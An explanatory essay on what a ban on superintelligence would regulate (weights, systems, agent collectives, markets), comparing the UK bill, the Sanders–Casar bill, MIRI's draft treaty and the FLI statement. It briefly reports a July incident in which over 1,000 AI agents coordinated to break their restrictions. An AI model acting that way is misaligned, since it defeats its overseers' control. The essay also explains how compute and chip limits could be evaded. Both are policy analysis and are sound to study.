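# Model, system or collective: what a ban on superintelligence would regulate

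## The things a ban could name, from trained weights to networks of agents

A ban on superintelligence is a proposed law or treaty that would forbid building artificial intelligence (AI) able to outdo people at nearly all mental work. Several such proposals appeared in 2025 and 2026. Any ban needs a unit of regulation, the thing that it names, tests and prohibits, and AI has several candidates. One is a trained model's weights, which are a file of numbers. Another is the software that feeds the model instructions and carries out its requests. A third is a group of copies running at once, which can number in the thousands and may belong to one company or to many unrelated owners. Road law has long had separate rules for engines, vehicles, drivers and traffic, but AI law has no settled division of that kind.

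### How training produces weights

Nearly all leading AI today consists of neural networks, which are layers of small computing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights largely determine the network's output for a given input. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It shows the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares the network's guess with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimate that this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the network in post-training, using narrower sets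 of examples and a scoring scheme that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to set the weights.

Weights can't compute anything without an architecture, the exact specification of how the numbers combine. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the two together make a model. Its review of laws, technical standards and academic papers found 83 definitions of an AI system and closely related terms, but only 43 of an AI model. It defines a system as one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that ties the parts together. An adapter, a small set of extra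 trained numbers that someone attaches to a model to specialise it, counts as part of the model. The standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation do not, and neither does a database that the product searches for facts. A content filter could count either way, since some filters contain trained numbers of their own.

Companies use "model" and "system" more loosely. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system card" with GPT-4. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters that belong to the product around the model.

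The weights usually stay fixed once a product is in use. The exception is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning during use, and this is a problem for any law that relies on a one-time test.

### Copies, inference and scaffolds

Because the weights are a file, anyone who holds them can duplicate them for almost nothing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, treats training as a fixed cost whose product can then run as any number of instances, or running copies. Hardware limits that number, but running a copy takes far less hardware than training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) contrasts the tens of thousands of chips that a large training run can need with the 16 that can serve DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Large operators have automated the copying and deployment. In the set-up that the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*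 (2026) describes, the training chips send updated weights to many full replicas, and a control program can start new deployments in seconds. Some developers publish their models as open weights, which anyone can download, run and change, and the developers cannot recall those copies.

Running a trained model is called inference, and the arithmetic it takes is inference compute. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes roughly two FLOP for every parameter in use. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses inference compute to estimate how many human workers GPT-5 could match. OpenAI's chips for running models in 2025 could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, and GPT-5 needed perhaps 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Combined with figures on ChatGPT use, this gave a median of about 19 trillion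 tokens a day. A person thinking at normal speed for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's daily output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used far more tokens than that to complete a day's worth of software tasks, and adjusting for this lowered the number to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate is useful only as a rough order of magnitude and covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, but it shows that one set of weights can do the work of a great many people at once.

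Inference compute can also go into a single answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and more steps often improve results on hard problems. An operator can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the best, which works especially well where software can check the answers. So the same weights perform better or worse depending on how much compute the operator uses to run them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training.

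A model on its own turns one input into one output and stops. A scaffold is software that calls the model repeatedly until a task is done or the budget runs out. It gives the model the task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code. When the model's output is a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to a running record, and calls the model again with the longer record. Notes saved to a file serve as memory. The model with its scaffold, tools, data access and computing power is a system. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. A system that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction is an agent.

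Scaffolds can also start other agents. OpenAI's guide for software developers includes a sample request that has three agents check one code change for errors, security holes and missing tests. A single setting caps how many agents run at once. When someone combines the work of many agents, those agents form a collective, whether they are copies of one model or of several.

### What a prohibition has to specify

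A ban must specify what it covers, what act it forbids and who is responsible. What it covers comes first because, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without a way to tell whether a given product belongs to it.

Chapter II of the European Union's AI Act, which bans ten practices, specifies the object of the ban, the prohibited acts and who is responsible. The object is an AI system put to a listed purpose, such as social scoring. The prohibited acts are placing the system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Responsibility falls on providers, who supply systems, and deployers, who use them, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban's reach depends heavily on how officials interpret the prohibited acts. The law firm Freshfields notes that under the European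 Commission's guidelines, "placing on the market" includes letting a customer's software send requests over the internet to a system on the supplier's own machines. A company can therefore place a system on the market without handing over its weights.

Courts can try only a human being or an organisation for breaking a ban, because an AI system has no legal personality. In 2025 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, discussed changing this but thought it unclear whether any current system is advanced enough to warrant it, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

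The object a ban names affects which acts it prohibits and who the defendant is. If the law names weights, the natural acts to prohibit are training, keeping, copying and publishing them, and the defendant is whoever ran the training or holds the file. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, but usually nobody can measure what a model can do until the run is over. Under a ban on training weights with some forbidden ability, a developer would therefore discover the offence only after committing it, unless the law also used a stand-in such as compute.

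A law that names systems forbids acts such as connecting a model to tools, offering the resulting system to customers, or switching it on, so the defendant may be a company that never trained a model. Entity-based regulation is triggered by a feature of the organisation, such as its spending on AI, and places duties on the firm as a whole. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes rules of this kind that would cover every model a firm develops, including those kept for internal use, along with its research practices and internal processes. A ban on a network with many owners might forbid joining it or running the exchange its members use.

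At least one court has already had to choose between a model and the system built on it. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers had used another company's language model, and they argued that it could already write sexual text when they got it. Sun and colleagues recount that the court focused on what the developers had added, namely altered standing instructions, the safety settings and the design of the conversations. If the judges had treated the model as the source of the offence, attention would have shifted towards the company that made it.

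A legal remedy can restrict one part of an AI system and leave another alone. Clearview AI, an American company, matches photographs of faces against billions of images from the web. A settlement in the United States restricted access to its database of faceprints but not its matching algorithm, which Clearview could go on selling. Regulators in the EU, Canada and Australia acted against the database as well. Differences in privacy law explain most of that gap, but the American remedy worked only because the database could be separated from the algorithm. Personal information is harder to separate once it has shaped a model's weights. Italy's data protection authority faced this problem in 2023, when it restricted the ChatGPT service over data that had already been used to train the underlying model.

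Statutes written at different times regulate different things. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the rules of the EU, India, the United States and China to an imaginary product, a chest X-ray reader that also retrieves records, drafts referrals and books appointments. It concludes that those rules govern the model and its data but can miss later stages, such as the actions an agent takes.

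### One model in five arrangements

Take a single trained model and call it M. Its weights stay the same throughout what follows. Only the use changes.

**(1) M answers one question.** A customer types a question, M replies, and the exchange ends. A tester would examine M by asking it questions, and would have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing power to bring out the most a model can do. Too little effort would understate M's abilities. The obvious defendant is the developer that trained M, or the company that serves it, if different. The customer could face charges only if the law forbade use, although with open weights the customer and the operator might be the same person, running M on rented chips.

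**(2) M works for a day as an agent.** Somebody has given it a scaffold, a browser, a place to run code and the password to an email account. Asking M questions is no longer a sufficient test. The tester has to examine the whole system, including what it has permission to touch and how long it may run, and a fair test of a day's work may take a day. Two testers who build different scaffolds can get different results from the same M. The possible defendants now include the firm that built the scaffold and the customer who set the task and handed over the password, as well as the developer of M.

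**(3) M runs as 10,000 copies on one problem.** In September 2026 OpenAI put a collective of about that size to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and had a solution about 88 hours after launching the first agents. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups, exchanged 2.7 million messages within them, and produced about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent. People chose the problem, gave rival versions of it to different groups, moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. They also swapped in a further-trained version of the model partway through, so the collective did not have one fixed set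 of weights.

Testing a single copy of M would reveal little about such a collective. A test would have to cover the whole arrangement, including its division into groups and its rules for passing messages, and a full-scale trial is expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort in the "millions of dollars". The person to charge is fairly easy to find, since someone had to pay for and launch 10,000 agents. At OpenAI that was also the developer. The situation would be different for a customer who rented the same capacity, and for the cloud company that supplied the chips.

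**(4) M does most of the work of a company.** Copies of M write the software, answer customers, keep the books and draft the plans, while a handful of people sign contracts and approve large payments. A tester would now be examining an organisation, and the useful evidence would be records showing who or what made each decision, which approvals involved real review, and what the firm could still do with M switched off. A prosecutor can charge the company, because it is a legal person, and can also charge its directors if the law allows. The developer of M may have done no more than sell access. Many offences, though, require proof that someone knew or intended something, which may be hard to show if M made the decision and no director reviewed it. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) discusses this "mental element" under its own heading.

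**(5) Thousands of owners each run M, and their agents trade with one another.** One agent buys data, another sells computing time, and a third resells what it bought from both. No one designed the network as a whole. The agents may adapt to each other's behaviour, so a tester would need to study the traffic between them, using logs scattered among thousands of owners, or build a simulated market that might not resemble the real one. Every agent in this example runs M, but a real market would mix models. Some writers use the term "patchwork AGI" for general ability that arises from many less general agents working together.

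It is unclear whom to charge. Each owner is responsible for one agent, which may have done nothing unlawful. The developer supplied M but directed none of the trades. An exchange operator, if there is one, wrote the market's rules but may never have seen M's weights. In the worst case, "no natural or legal person is liable", in the Law Commission's words, as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*.

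## Defining superintelligence by its effects and leaving the unit open

Most ban proposals forbid any AI that has a given power, such as the ability to overthrow a government, however its builders put it together. They do not specify whether the ban applies to models, systems, companies or networks.

The argument for this approach is that a ban should cover anything that poses the danger it is meant to prevent. If a single model, 10,000 copies working together and a company run by AI could each take over a country, a law that named only models would leave two of them legal. Developers could also get around a limit on training compute by using more inference compute to get the same results, or a limit on single systems by dividing a system in two. Technical definitions become outdated quickly, whereas a definition based on effects can apply to designs that nobody has thought of yet.

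The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a toxic chemical by the harm it can do to people or animals, regardless of its origin or method of production, so a government can't escape the treaty by inventing a new nerve agent. Inspectors use separate lists of named chemicals to decide what to look for.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and MIRI's draft treaty

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support (quoted in full in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive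 tasks". "All humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together, and outperforming everyone together is a far higher bar. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A petition can leave open whether the AI in question is a model, a system or a collective, but a treaty or statute eventually has to settle it.

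The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a treaty, which appears on the website If Anyone Builds It. The treaty defines AI as a "computational system" that performs tasks requiring thought, planning, learning or action in the world. It defines superintelligence as any AI so far above human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A computational system can be one machine or many, so this wording covers a collective as well as a single model.

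Inspectors would rarely have to apply that definition to a particular machine, because the treaty presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its computing limits without permission from a new international agency is trying to build superintelligence. The operative rules are therefore less neutral about the unit than the definition is. They deal with training runs, meaning any process that adjusts a model's parameters, and with clusters of chips. Chips in different places count as one cluster if someone has networked them to run workloads together. But the treaty's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes prompting and anything else that does not change a trained model's parameters, so someone who invented a much better scaffold would have created a more capable system without using any of those methods.

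### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also impose a pause on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has set clear rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has poor prospects in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

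Three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, gave a broader definition. It covered any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Neither Stan nor Cappelletti mentions the "easily be modified" wording when describing the introduced bill, so it may not have survived. The wording addresses a weakness in bans on systems. Without it, a company could keep a powerful model on a disk with no tools attached and argue truthfully that the model could not do anything, even though somebody could add a scaffold in an afternoon.

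American gun law has used the same approach. The assault weapons ban of 1994 covered magazines that could be readily converted to hold more than ten rounds. A gunsmith can test whether a magazine meets that description, but "easily" is harder to judge for AI, because a change that is routine for a large laboratory may be impossible for a hobbyist. It is also unclear whether modifying includes connecting model M to a browser, which changes the system around M, or launching 10,000 copies of M, which changes nothing in M. If launching copies counts, a single copy on a laptop becomes illegal once a large enough group of copies would be dangerous.

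The word "match" also makes the definition considerably easier to meet. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The earlier definition might therefore have covered a product already on sale.

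In the same announcement, Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", which suggests a single entity. Yet *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his office, cites a July incident as a main reason for the bill. In that incident, over 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to break their restrictions.

### The UK bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support the bill, and backbench bills without government support seldom become law. The section numbers below come from the draft that was online in May 2026, ControlAI's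 *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The central definition barely changed between that draft and September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes it with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities".

Section 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". The definition doesn't mention models, weights or scaffolds, so a chatbot, a fleet of agents and perhaps a whole market could qualify. Only the word "its" hints at a unit, by implying that a system has developers, which a network that grew out of thousands of separate decisions may not have.

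Under section 3, an AI system is an artificial superintelligence (ASI) system if it can seriously damage national security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This test doesn't measure intelligence or compare the system with people. It might therefore include a fairly narrow program that could knock out police communications across the country but exclude a brilliant system with no means of attacking anything.

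Section 5 lists four "precursor skills" that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently", which section 5(4) defines by how little people contribute. A system still acts independently if a person's involvement is nominal, or if the person only supplies resources, access or labour at the system's direction.

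This clause suits a company run by copies of M, since directors who sign whatever the copies draft do not make M's work their own. But the clause discounts only human involvement, so help from other AI does not affect whether a system acts independently. An agent that could break into a network only by hiring five other agents would therefore seem to have the hacking skill, and so might every other agent in the same market.

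Section 14 makes it a crime to pursue automated AI research and development, which section 6 defines as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out a substantial part of AI research. The work can be anything from choosing hypotheses to designing chips. This definition avoids the problem of the unit almost completely, because the number of systems and how they fit together make no difference. Its weakness is that AI has "material autonomy" only if it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A laboratory could therefore try to avoid the ban by having an employee approve every stage, and section 6 has no equivalent of the words in section 5(4) that disregard nominal involvement.

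Section 7 forbids developing an ASI system, or helping to develop one, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Helping includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill, so writing a better scaffold could be an offence even if nobody trained anything. Section 13 requires ministers to prescribe precautions, but most of those it lists concern training, such as filtering the training data and not rewarding dangerous behaviour. Section 9 forbids deploying or operating an ASI system, but only if the person does so intentionally. The maximum sentence for these offences is life imprisonment.

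Section 12 requires any supplier of computing capacity that ministers have designated to record who its customers are, how much capacity each one gets and, if it knows, what they use it for. The supplier must also file regular returns on any customer whose share exceeds a set proportion of its capacity. These duties apply to all computing on AI chips, including both training and running models. One customer with 10,000 agents would probably appear in the returns. Thousands of customers with one agent each would appear only in the supplier's own register, which officials can inspect on request but which would not show that the agents were working together.

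The bill's forfeiture rules are quite specific about parts. If a court convicts someone of developing, deploying or operating an ASI system, it must order the forfeiture of any relevant "artefact", which under section 17(7) means weights, partly trained models, training data, source code, hardware, research records, and every copy or derivative of them. The court must then have these destroyed, unless investigators need them. Suppose a model, M, is harmless alone and dangerous only in groups of 10,000 copies. The forbidden system is the group, but the order would also cover M's weights, which may be in ordinary use elsewhere. If M has open weights, the court could not reach most of the copies.

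Only section 35 refers to abilities that build up across several sources. It requires a minister to report to Parliament each year on international risks, including the "emergence, aggregation or coalescence of capabilities" that might bring a precursor skill to a dangerous level. ControlAI evidently considered this possibility, but the section places no duty on anyone whose agents contribute to it.

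Only a "person" can be guilty of the offences. Under section 36 that can be a human being, a company, a partnership, an unincorporated association or any other entity capable of legal liability, but not an AI system. An unincorporated association, such as a club, is a group whose members have agreed to pursue something together, and strangers whose agents happen to trade have made no such agreement. Section 38 also requires a substantial part of the activity's steps to take place in the UK, which would be hard to prove for a network spread over thirty countries.

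Sobel has also proposed an amendment to another bill, on cyber security. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence in this context as AI systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability. Although this definition is based on effects, the amendment would give ministers power over data centres, which they could order to shut down in an emergency.

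### The five arrangements under each definition

The table shows whether each text's definition would apply if M gained the forbidden power only in the given arrangement. For the American bill, it uses the definition that Stan reports.

| How M is used | Statement on Superintelligence | MIRI's draft treaty | UK bill | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Answers one question | Covers | Unclear | Unclear | Covers |
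| (2) Works for a day as an agent | Covers | Covers | Covers | Covers |
| (3) Runs as 10,000 copies | Probably covers | Covers | Covers | Probably covers |
| (4) Does most of a company's work | Unclear | Unclear | Probably covers | Unclear |
| (5) Trades as agents of many owners | Unclear | Misses unplanned harm | Covers the network, perhaps no offender | Unclear |

All four texts apply easily to a single agent, which seems close to what their drafters imagined. A model that only answers questions is harder to classify. It can outperform people at cognitive tasks, which satisfies the Statement and the first half of the American definition. But it cannot carry out a plan unless a person or a scaffold acts on its answers, and both MIRI's definition and the UK's depend on what the AI itself could do.

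With 10,000 copies, the difficulty is deciding what to count. Tests of AI usually compare one system with one person, and no single copy of M would pass such a test in this case. The term "computational system" covers the copies together because they share a task and an operator. The other texts probably do too, although a defendant could argue that the copies are 10,000 separate systems, each of them legal.

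If M's copies could disempower a government only because the company's human directors sign contracts and open bank accounts, a defendant could argue that the power belongs to the company, not the AI. Section 5(4) of the UK bill counters that argument for precursor skills. Section 3, which defines the ASI system itself, has no matching clause, though a court might well apply the same reasoning there.

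The definitions differ most when applied to the market of agents. MIRI's definition and the second half of the American one require an ability to plan the catastrophe. Thousands of trading agents might push people out of every important decision without any plan, and these definitions would miss that. Section 3 of the UK bill has no such requirement, so it could cover the market as a whole. But section 9 requires intention, and each owner intentionally operates only a single agent, which is not an ASI system. A prosecutor might have a stronger case against the operator of an exchange, by arguing that the operator recklessly helped a dangerous system to develop.

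### Whether such a ban can act in time

A ban defined by effects may also apply too late. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay from September 2025, makes this argument about proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. If a law identifies the forbidden AI only by the disaster it causes, nobody can apply the law until the disaster has happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to apply it. The essay adds that ordinary law can tolerate vague categories because a court that confuses murder with manslaughter does limited damage. Companies would also exploit the vagueness, much as multinationals follow the letter of tax law while defeating its purpose.

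The objection is weaker against these four texts than against the slogans the lawyer had in mind. The texts forbid a capacity, using words such as "can", "could" and "capable", and criminal law often does the same. Owning a bomb, for example, is a crime whether or not it goes off. But the texts offer no safe way to prove the capacity. An expert can estimate a bomb's force from its materials, and a chemist can test a trace of suspected nerve agent, but nobody can safely test whether an AI could defeat the army by letting it try. A prosecutor would have to reason from smaller tests, which defence experts would interpret differently. So although the wording allows early action, the evidence might come too late for it.

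The lawyer proposes banning earlier, more measurable steps under strict liability, so a prosecutor need not prove intention or carelessness. The model is nuclear arms control, and the lawyer cites figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or a missile that carries 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. International inspectors use the plutonium figure to decide how closely to account for material, and the missile figure comes from an export-control arrangement, so neither is really a treaty ban. Still, an inspector can weigh plutonium. For AI, the lawyer suggests limits based on a system's ability to replicate itself, gather resources or deceive systematically, but offers them only as illustrations.

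The bills already contain precursor rules like this. Under section 8 of the UK bill, a court presumes a substantial risk if someone's work has materially improved a precursor skill. Section 29 lets a minister halt an activity for up to six months when a skill approaches a dangerous level, even if nobody has broken the law. These powers fill much of the gap in timing, but they are much less precise than a threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium. An improvement is "material" if a qualified evaluator would consider it a meaningful increase, and evaluators disagree about which increases are meaningful.

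The American bill goes further by forbidding anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece. The bill lists six, beginning with the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and modifying its own functions. Reason notes that the sponsors' press release said today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the bill would outlaw products now in use, though Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems.

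Supporters of a ban could accept this because lawmakers can relax a limit set too early but may have no chance to correct one set too late. The limits in MIRI's treaty follow that reasoning, and the treaty provides for revising them. But a ban on possession that starts with today's models has to deal with the people who already have them. If one popular open-weights model has a listed characteristic, everyone who has downloaded it possesses a forbidden system.

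Precursor rules also bring back the choice of unit that the definitions avoided. The UK's precursor skills belong to "an AI system", a term whose scope remains open. The American pause depends on the number of operations used to train a model. If three models each took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and a company combined them in one product, the total would be 1.5 × 10²⁵. The pause would apply if officials added the three figures, but not if they counted each model separately.

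## The case for banning trained models

The main argument for banning trained models is that all five uses of model M depend on the same weights. Without them there is no agent, no group of 10,000 copies and no company run by those copies, because a scaffold needs a model to call. If a law stopped developers from producing such weights, nobody would have to decide which later arrangement of them was dangerous.

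Weights are also easier for a court to deal with than most of what is built around them. An engineer can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon, and a group of agents may exist only until its task is done, but weights can sit unchanged on a disk for years. An investigator can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes. A court can order the holder to delete the file, and a developer who has lost every copy would have to pay for another training run to replace it.

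But deletion works only while someone can account for every copy, and copying costs almost nothing. Supporters of this approach therefore concentrate on the training run, which is slow and expensive and needs a lot of specialised hardware. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on MIRI's draft treaty, Scher estimated that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about as much electricity as a home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town and is hard to hide.

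The other reason to act at the training stage is that developers can estimate a run's compute before it begins, but not the resulting model's ability, and an inspector can check the estimate against the chips. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the treaty would ideally limit what an AI can do, but by the time anyone can test that, it may be too late to contain the AI. Compute is only a rough measure of ability, because better data or a better algorithm can let a smaller run produce a stronger model.

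### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's treaty is the most detailed ban of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives its fifteen articles with notes on each. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters through "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". This covers pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and learning from rewards, and would also cover a product that keeps adjusting its weights during use. Post-training means any run after a model's pre-training, or any training of a model that already existed when the treaty took effect.

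The treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³. Developers need no permission for runs below 10²² FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the number of operations, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, at the site. These runs may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can demand checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model, and can order a pause if it finds something alarming. It can also allow exceptions, such as for self-driving cars or medical technology, and some of these may go above 10²⁴.

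Leading companies already train models with far more computation than these limits allow. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill begins ten times higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP.

MIRI acknowledges that its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a gamble, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. It is betting that 10²⁴ is too little with the algorithms and data available when the treaty comes into force. Erring on the low side is reasonable if the danger is as great as MIRI thinks. But a limit this low would restrict many companies whose models nobody considers dangerous, and someone who thinks the risk is much lower would not accept that.

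The draft sets a limit for each run but doesn't specify whether several runs on the same model add up. Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would total 9 × 10²³, nine times what the treaty allows in a single run. Inspectors would see each of those runs, because each is above 10²² FLOP, and could refuse the later ones. A developer who kept every run just under 10²² FLOP would not need to ask anyone, and would be limited only by a shortage of chips outside the monitored sites.

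### The sixteen-chip rule

That shortage is deliberate. Under the treaty, any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility where inspectors can check how it is used. Chips count as a cluster if they are in one place, share a workload over a network, or are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Hobbyists would rarely own that many.

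The number is based on how long a training run would take. The treaty rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, so sixteen of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ a second. At full use they would reach 10²² operations in about a week and the forbidden level of 10²⁴ in about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years. Scher and colleagues get the same times by assuming, more realistically, that the chips use a shorter number format, which doubles their speed, but sit idle half the time. A secret run is possible, but it would take two years, and somebody might notice or report it.

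But a cluster of this size would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in only 73 days. Someone with a legal set of chips could therefore take a powerful open-weights model and give it a prohibited amount of extra training.

Finding the clusters is also a problem. Each country would have 120 days to locate and register all of its own. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable". An earlier version of the treaty, which Scher described in August 2025, set the threshold at eight chips. The rule would probably work well against large companies but much less well against a government that wanted to hide a few hundred chips from its rivals.

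### Why the limits shrink

A fixed limit on compute gets weaker every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3).

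| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4.2 | 10²² | 1 week |

By the end of the second year, an unmonitored cluster could already produce the forbidden capability in about three months. After 4.2 years, a developer could produce it in a training run that requires no permission.

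The treaty's technical body could respond by lowering the limits, but only for a few years. To keep the illegal run at two years, it would have to cut the permitted cluster threefold each year, from 16 H100s to about five, then two, then less than one. MIRI estimates that an H100 is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most home computers, so after roughly three and a half to four and a half years the permitted cluster would be no more powerful than a single home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

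Algorithmic progress may also be faster than threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis MIRI published in December 2025, suggests that the compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities might fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, the drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take just under 14 months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7 on its own, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

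The calculation shows why a ban on large training runs isn't enough on its own, so MIRI would also restrict research. Article VIII covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips or ways of making them. Officials would classify some of this research as controlled and monitor it. They would ban the rest, and nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish it. Work on particular applications such as drug discovery would stay legal.

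This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, and Scher calls it one of the weak points. The main reason for hope is that few people do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work. But Scher says the method depends on humans doing the research. If AI does most of it, inspectors would have to find out what people are asking their models. American law could also be an obstacle. The Atomic Energy Act treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the government dropped its best-known case under that rule in 1979, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule violates free speech.

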